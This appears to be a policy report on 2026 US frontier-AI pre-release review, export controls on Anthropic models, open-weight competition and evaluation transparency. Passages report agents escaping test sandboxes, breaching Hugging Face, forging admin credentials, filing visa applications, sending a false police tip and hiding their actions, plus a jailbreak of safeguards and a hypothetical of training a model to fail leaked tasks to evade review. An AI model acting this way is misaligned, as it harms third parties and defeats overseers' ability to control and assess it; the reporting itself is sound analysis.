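Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline for legislation included independent safety testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. He also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

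### Where the bills stand

None of the three proposals is law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor is the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft.

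Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has objected angrily to anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

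## The argument that the review is an unofficial licence

The MONITOR Act would set up a licence openly, but some critics think the Trump administration already runs one unofficially. In August 2026 Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at the R Street Institute, accused officials of "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reported. He meant a licence that exists in practice but not in law. On this view, few developers would risk skipping the review, because officials have other ways to hurt a company that displeases them.

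### One phrase, different remedies

Some people who worry about an unofficial licence want the government to do less. Thierer expected the new arrangement to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's. David Sacks, whose concerns reportedly held up the May draft, dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days, according to media reports cited by the Brennan Center.

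Neither man is clearly against all review. Sacks reportedly accepted a short one, and Thierer's institute signed the September letter asking officials to publish the framework. But anyone who wants developers to decide alone can use the same argument to conclude that officials should stop pressing companies to take part.

Others would accept compulsory controls if they were open and limited by law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps since April add up to a licence, although no single step creates one. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic in June may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional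 override. Its main fear is favouritism. It points out that under secret rules, officials could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way also wants compulsory vetting. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), he calls the present system "ad hoc governance" in which the White House ultimately makes the decisions.

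Law firms have warned companies in more cautious terms. Ropes & Gray told clients in June that the voluntary framework could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A company that stays out might face informal pressure or damage to its reputation as its rivals join. The newsletter writer hightechir similarly writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that "the incentives do the coercing".

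That kind of pressure doesn't require a threat. If banks start to prefer reviewed models, developers will want reviews, much as software firms pay for security audits that no law requires. Calling the arrangement a licence is a stronger claim, because it implies that officials can stop a release and that companies know it. The main evidence for that claim is what happened to Anthropic in June.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

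Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners for defensive cyber work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

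Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights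 AI power struggle* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

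Anthropic replied that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. After examining Amazon's report, the company found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If those tests were sound, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

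Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's account of their view is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as grounds for a worldwide shutdown.

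### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

Two weeks of talks led to a partial release of Mythos 5 on June 26, but Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he announced that the controls in the June 12 letter "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

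Anthropic's technical change was fairly small. It trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

Anthropic made larger promises about future models. It would give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its technical staff would work beside the evaluators, and it would set aside computing power for government testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Anthropic presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary work with the government, and it had probably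 offered some of them before the shutdown.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Severity would depend on how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. An unnamed source told Axios that the government might have avoided export controls if a standard like this had existed in June (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

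Lutnick lifted the controls on the condition that the Commerce Department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm notes that the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. They may or may not match the promises Anthropic published.

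If Anthropic's right to supply its models to foreigners depends on giving government testers early access, the company can no longer decline a review as freely as the June order suggests, because it could lose that right by refusing. The review would then be very close to a licence, though only for Anthropic.

Lutnick's later remarks fit this reading. When asked on September 2 whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

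### Why the order did not protect Anthropic

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an order with a clause against mandatory licensing. Many readers took the clause as a ban. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, says the framework "explicitly forbids any mandatory licensing". The Center for American Progress calls the government's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order.

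The clause only stops officials from citing Section 3 of the order as their authority for a licence, because it begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize". They can still use powers from other sources, as Section 5 confirms by leaving intact any "authority granted by law" to a department or its head.

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which Congress and the Commerce Department had made years earlier. His action may have gone against the spirit of the order. Trump could have told the department not to use its powers this way, but the text he signed didn't include that instruction.

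It is harder to say whether export-control law gave Lutnick this power. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

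The law firm found several problems with this. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although its export bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the provider didn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. A regulation about particular countries is also an odd basis for restricting every foreign person.

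Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls soon afterwards, which removed most of what the suit had asked the court to undo. Unless a court rules on the question of authority anyway, the department can claim the same authority again, and the next developer won't know whether a court would uphold the claim.

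Members of Congress also objected to the process. Kessler told them that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, don't have to formally approve an is-informed letter, and that no such review had taken place. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. According to Senator Gillibrand's office, senators asked the administration in August what public process and standards it uses to decide when a model is risky enough to restrict.

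The government has other powers besides export controls. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies disclose information, but Trump had not invoked it by July.

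### Was Anthropic punished for refusing?

The timing counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which companies must accept a review or face export controls. Lutnick acted seven weeks before officials finished the August framework, so Anthropic couldn't have declined a review under it. The company had also let the government test Fable 5 before launch. Officials acted because of a reported jailbreak, and perhaps also because they thought Anthropic had responded poorly. The June order contains no penalty for developers that don't take part.

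In one respect, the current system is worse for developers than a real licence would be. A company can usually rely on a licence until the authority revokes it through a known procedure, but a voluntary review gives no such protection. Anthropic cooperated and still lost its best products for almost three weeks.

| | Ordinary licence | Review under the June order | Directive of June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
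| Legal basis | A law requiring permission | An executive order and a voluntary framework | Export-control law, used in a new way |
| Who must comply | Everyone the law covers | No one | One company, for two models |
| Timing | Before release | Before release | Three days after release |
| Result of ignoring it | The release is illegal | No stated penalty | Supplying a foreign person breaks export rules |

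The review and the directive are separate in law, but Kessler connected them. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the June order. This is the best official evidence for the unofficial-licence argument, because the head of the export-control office described his powers as a reason to join a voluntary programme.

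Kessler was answering a question, not announcing a policy of punishing every refusal. At the same hearing he called the controls on Anthropic a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When asked whether the administration would set public rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Three weeks later the White House told companies that it would not publish the framework. Axios reported in September that even the companies that helped shape it were "essentially relying on memory" of its contents.

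### How free other companies are to say no

OpenAI faced a similar choice two weeks after the shutdown, when it limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post, because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported that OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step and said such government reviews were not sustainable. In July the company released the model widely, after what Axios described as a green light from the administration. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

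The White House's statement may be literally true. Officials didn't need to grant formal approval if OpenAI was willing to wait until they stopped objecting. OpenAI had an obvious reason to wait, because the action against Anthropic was only two weeks old.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. Around the time Trump signed the June order, before the shutdown, the company had called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A company that wants mandatory tests may well agree to a voluntary one without being threatened. OpenAI's cooperation therefore shows that the government's request worked, but it doesn't show that the company agreed out of fear.

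The best test of the argument would be a developer's refusal to submit a covered model. If the developer then released the model without trouble, the claim that the review is an unofficial licence would be much weaker. Neither companies nor officials have to disclose a refusal, though, so the public might never learn of one.

Officials reportedly pressed Meta in June to sign a CAISI agreement. Meta still attended the August briefing, so holding out apparently did not lead to lasting exclusion. But this is only a partial comparison, because delaying a general agreement is a much milder step than refusing to show officials a particular model they want to see.

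Smaller developers that officials haven't briefed may not take part because they don't know enough about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). If officials don't press those companies to join, the review will be voluntary for them in practice, even if the largest developers feel pressure to take part.

### The demand for incident reports

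In October the administration dropped the word "voluntary" for a different activity, reporting incidents that AI models cause. Axios' sources said the August framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly when they involved unreleased models. This gap had become obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

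On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

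The statement didn't specify a penalty or a law that created the duty. The task force's leaders mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the Accord, but the Accord is voluntary and binds at most the six companies that signed it. A public statement can't by itself create a legal duty for every AI company in the country. A developer that had seen the June shutdown might still prefer to report an incident rather than dispute whether the law required it.

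This demand for incident reports supports the wider claim that officials expect companies to obey them even when they haven't passed a rule. It is weaker evidence about pre-release review, because a company can report every incident without sharing its unreleased models.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Members didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

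## What the exclusions do to risk coverage and competition

Any pressure US officials put on companies to join the review falls mainly on American developers of closed models. The August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and officials want to see closed models shortly before launch. Some critics say this leaves dangerous models, and dangerous stages of a model's life, uncovered. Others worry about competition, because customers might come to prefer models the government has examined.

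### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Leaving out open-weight models matters because several leading ones released since 2024 were two to six months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to when the open model's weights came out.

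The strongest of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. No open-weight model had overtaken it by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, came out on December 1 and was 175 days behind. On the index, it reached the level of Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using in June. The index measures general ability, so Ergo may be much worse than Fable 5 at hacking, which was the department's concern. A government tester could have checked that before Ergo's release, but Amazon would have had to arrange the test outside the framework, perhaps through a separate agreement with CAISI.

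Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at an average of four months in early 2026. UK AISI found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

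The choice of tests explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a new problem, because developers are less likely to have trained on those tasks.

The gap may also be widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in November that the gap could reach nine months. Chinese developers were losing access to rented Nvidia chips, and American companies had made it harder to copy their models through distillation.

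Closed models reach each level first in all these estimates, which supports the administration's choice to concentrate on them. By testing the best closed model, officials learn roughly what open-weight models will be able to do some months later. Suppose a developer gives a closed model to its trusted partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on March 29. An open-weight model that matched it 64 days after the public release would arrive on June 1. By then, the partners would have had three months to use the closed model to repair their systems, and everyone else would have had two.

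This early warning covers abilities but not safeguards, which differ from one model to the next.

### How well Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack

Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers before publishing it. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the finished model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

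The Next Web reported that the previous model scored 33%. By these figures, the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement, so the open-weight model that anyone can download is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a developer can publish any cyber ability that some closed model already has. But an open-weight release can add risk even if a closed model is equally capable, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

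ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology site, lists scores on two other cyber tests:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 54.4 | 15.0 |

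Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 were level on Raschka's index, but Kimi did worse on both of these tests. Astra, which the government reviewed, was well ahead of everything else. The closed models might have scored higher still without their safeguards, which pass some requests to a fallback model. On this evidence, the review does cover the models that are best at hacking.

But a weaker model can still do serious damage. GLM-5.3 has the lowest scores in the table, yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Moonshot's restraint also doesn't limit other developers' models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own hacking test, higher than the filtered Kimi.

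The size of the largest models limits who can run them privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too much for an amateur with a gaming PC. A foreign intelligence service could still run the model, and so could a criminal group that can rent servers.

### Testing without the developer's consent

On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model is open-weight, so CAISI ran it itself on cloud servers and didn't need the developer's consent. On a benchmark of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI estimated the model's score at 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier overall, while DeepSeek's own results had implied a gap of about two months.

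An official who relied on DeepSeek's figures rather than CAISI's partly private tests would have overestimated the threat. CAISI had also evaluated earlier DeepSeek models and found security shortcomings that could put American users at risk.

Evaluations like these can help officials decide which systems to protect first and which models to keep off government computers, but they come too late to change the release. A tester who thought Moonshot's filtering was too weak could have argued for stronger filtering before November 4, but can now hope to influence only the company's next model.

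China's government is best placed to step in before Chinese models are released. In October it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, The Indian Express reported. The proposal was a draft, and it is uncertain how officials would apply it to the weights of a general-purpose model that can do both.

### Risks before a model is ready for release

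The June order bases the timing of the review on the developer's planned release date. A model can cause harm well before then, while its developer is testing it or using it internally.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the safety group Redwood Research to examine events from June 26 to July 13.

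OpenAI had already seen models escaping from their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Two models took part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its safeguards, and a more capable research model. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. Reviews under the June order are scheduled by counting back from a release date, so government testers wouldn't have seen the prototype however closely OpenAI followed the order.

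The government examined GPT-5.6 that summer, but the order concerns a model's cyber abilities, and the breach also depended on how securely OpenAI ran its own tests. A tester could correctly measure how well GPT-5.6 hacks without learning that OpenAI's test environment was insecure.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, another internal model from GPT-6 Astra's family found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. A 30-day review of Astra would also have started too late to coincide with the events METR investigated. OpenAI first gave Astra to outside organisations on September 3, so the 30-day window could have opened on August 4 at the earliest, three weeks after the last of those events.

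METR had already found similar behavior in a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. All four companies gave METR their most capable internal models for the study, which shows that developers will sometimes let outsiders examine a model they aren't about to release.

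Officials have good reason to prefer testing near-final models, but evaluators could also check a company's strongest internal model every few months, whether or not the company plans to release it. They would still examine the finished version before launch. This would mean more work for a small group of testers.

The reported limit on employees' access might restrict internal use during the review, but by then the company may already have used the model for months to write its software. Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

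State laws do little to fill the gap. California requires the largest developers to report regularly to the state on the risks of using their models internally, but it keeps the reports private and sets no minimum standard for their contents. A legal researcher quoted by Transformer thought the Hugging Face breach would not count as a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law.

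### Does skipping the review save time?

Being left out of the review might help or hurt a developer. Nolan reported both views in August without naming anyone who held them. Some people thought exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory hurdles than the leaders. Others expected it to push customers towards closed models that looked "government-approved".

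*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, had made both arguments in May, when officials were still considering compulsory tests. It warned that testing before release would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage against foreign ones, and that the leading companies might use the tests to hold back open-source competitors.

According to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If a government review had delayed Fable 5.1 by a full 30 days, the gap would have shrunk to 34 days. A leading developer could therefore lose almost half its lead over the closest open-weight competitor.

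That is close to a worst case, because a review doesn't have to delay a launch by its full length. A developer can hand over a nearly finished model and use the review period to prepare its service and write documentation. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 until July at the government's request, but it attributed Astra's delays to work on its own safeguards.

Developers just behind the leaders benefit most from the time saved by skipping review. A start-up whose model is two years behind gains nothing from an exemption, because officials would not have asked to review that model.

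Chinese developers have also lost time to other American policies. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A month's exemption from a voluntary review is a small advantage for a company that can't get enough hardware to train its next model.

American open-weight developers face a different political risk: a ban on open weights, which would hurt them far more than a month of government testing. Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models.

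### Will customers prefer reviewed models?

The fear that buyers will favor "government-approved" models is understandable. A hospital choosing between two similar systems might pick the one the government had tested, partly because its managers could use the testing to defend their choice if something went wrong. Over time, this preference could turn an optional review into a barrier to new competitors.

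A certificate can influence customers only if they know about it, and this confidential review doesn't produce one. OpenAI didn't mention the review in its safety summary for Astra, which suggests the company didn't think it would help sell the model.

If the fear is justified, developers would probably start advertising their reviews and buyers would start asking for them. Evidence of this would likely appear in sales brochures, tenders and insurance questionnaires.

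Any effect on competition will most likely begin in government purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's main purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI for USAi, a shared government platform. Private contractors might copy whatever standard the agencies adopt.

Testing at the point of purchase could help open-weight developers. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that it can examine an open-weight model at that stage as easily as a closed one. The excluded developers would be at a disadvantage only if agencies asked for a review under the August framework, which open-weight models reportedly can't get.

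The available usage figures don't show customers abandoning open-weight models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In August 2026, the month of the White House briefing, eight of its ten most used models were open-weight and seven of those were Chinese, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But August was too early to see much effect from the framework, and programmers looking for a cheap model may choose very differently from a bank's compliance department.

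Closed providers, however, took 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That was almost a year before the June order, so the review can't be why they earned most of the money.

Some businesses were avoiding Chinese open-weight models long before the review. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) mentions several people whose organisations couldn't use Chinese open models for branding or compliance reasons, though it also quotes Airbnb's chief executive as saying that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If companies with such restrictions buy closed American models in 2027, their decision may have nothing to do with government testing. Other customers may leave simply because open-weight models have fallen further behind in ability, if that happens.

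Ergo's sales could help distinguish between these explanations. The model is American and open-weight, so a company that rejects Qwen for being Chinese wouldn't have that reason to reject Ergo. If banks and hospitals adopt it readily, the lack of a government review probably isn't deterring them. If they instead chose closed models of similar price and ability, and their contracts required a government review, the smaller developers' fear would look much better founded.

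## Which evaluation criteria can be published safely

A hospital that buys a government-reviewed model can't find out what the review tested. Officials could tell it much more without revealing the test questions, because evaluation criteria include several kinds of information, some far riskier to publish than others. The table lists seven levels of this information and compares what the public knows about reviews under the June order with what CAISI published in May 2026 about DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI tested without the developer's help.

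| Information | Review under the June order | CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and scope | Known only if someone involved mentions it | Public |
| Participants | No official list | Developer and comparison models named |
| Risk domains | Cyber, from the order; any others unknown | Five subject areas, including cyber |
| General method | Classified | Public, including software and processing limits |
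| Threshold | Apparently classified | None, since nothing depended on the score |
| Test questions | Classified | Two of the nine tests held back |
| Results for each model | Unpublished | Public for each test |

CAISI had not promised DeepSeek confidentiality, so the report doesn't show that American companies would accept the same treatment. But the report also gave scores for American models, such as 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber test. So in May, at least, the government was willing to publish a named American model's hacking score once the model was on sale.

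### Who was reviewed, and for what

If officials confirmed that they had reviewed a released model, and said which version they tested and for how long, buyers would no longer have to rely on an executive's remarks in an interview. An attacker could do very little with this information, and competitors would learn nothing about an upcoming launch. OpenAI's chief executive confirmed the review of GPT-6 Astra, and the British AI minister said that UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon. Neither disclosure led to any reported harm. CAISI has also disclosed totals, such as the 40-plus evaluations reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

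Publishing a list of participating developers would be similarly harmless, because five companies have already announced their testing agreements. An official list would also let a start-up that had not been invited see which companies the government was talking to.

Naming the trusted partners is riskier than publishing the criteria for selecting them. Each partner has early access to a model that is good at hacking, and someone trying to steal the model could use the names to look for the partner with the weakest security. Anthropic did name its launch partners for Mythos Preview, but those included Apple and Microsoft, which can defend themselves much better than a rural hospital can. Officials could publish the selection criteria immediately and withhold the partners' names until the model is generally available.

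The case for publishing the risk domains is strong. It would help a start-up whose model is strong in biology but mediocre at hacking, since the company can't currently tell whether officials want to see the model. Outside experts could also point out missing domains. A developer might neglect safeguards in areas that nobody tests, but secrecy gives little protection against this because the June order already names cyber and NIST has publicly assigned biology and chemistry to CAISI.

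### How the testers work

The best evidence that evaluators can safely publish their general method is what they have already published. CAISI described the software that let DeepSeek V4 Pro act as an agent and how much text the model could process. The limit was one million weighted tokens (small pieces of text, adjusted for cost) for the cyber test and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science test to check that it had set the model up properly. It also committed to a set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

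These details let readers challenge the results. Someone who thinks a determined attacker would pay for far more than a million tokens can object that the test understates the danger. CAISI warned that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in setup.

CAISI took a similar approach in a 21-page report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with appendices on the tests and the setup. Britain's AI Security Institute has described its cyber ranges and the four difficulty levels of its narrower tasks.

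NIST also publishes general advice for evaluators. In a January 2026 draft, it asks them to document what they are measuring and how they will use the results, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. CAISI was therefore still publishing on evaluation methods in late November, although HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it had released no regular safety assessments since August.

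An attacker who read all this would learn some of the testers' blind spots, such as the lack of active defenders in UK AISI's ranges. A developer could learn the processing limit and train a model to do its best work only after exceeding it, though that would also make the model worse for paying customers. These risks seem tolerable, except when a method draws on the NSA's intelligence work. Officials could withhold those methods and still publish who runs the tests, how many attempts a model gets and whether its safeguards are on.

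### What leaked questions do to a score

The test questions need much more protection. If test material gets into a model's training data, the score partly measures memory. This contamination usually raises scores, but a developer that wanted to avoid a review could use leaked questions to lower them.

In an invented example, a government benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and any model that solves at least 60 counts as a covered frontier model. A model that has never seen the tasks solves 65, so officials would want to review it. Then 20 tasks leak, and the developer trains the model to fail all of them. If the leaked tasks are of average difficulty, the model still solves 65% of the other 80. Its score drops to 52, below the threshold, even though it is just as good at hacking as before.

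The developer wouldn't need all 20. With eight leaked tasks, the expected score is 65% of 92, or 59.8, which is already too low.

Accidental contamination leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose a weaker model solves 55% of unseen tasks but has memorised the answers to the 20 leaked ones. It solves 44 of the other 80 tasks and all 20 leaked ones, for a score of 64, so officials spend up to 30 days reviewing a model that shouldn't have qualified.

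### How common contamination is

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four public base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, that the researchers hadn't shown them. The study counted a task as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

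The researchers covered 20 benchmarks and recalculated the scores, counting every leaked task as failed. HumanEval, in the table, is a widely used set of programming problems.

| Base model | HumanEval tasks leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked tasks marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
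| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, dropped from first place to last. The adjusted scores are deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked tasks without having memorised them. But the method misses leaks that a model doesn't write out.

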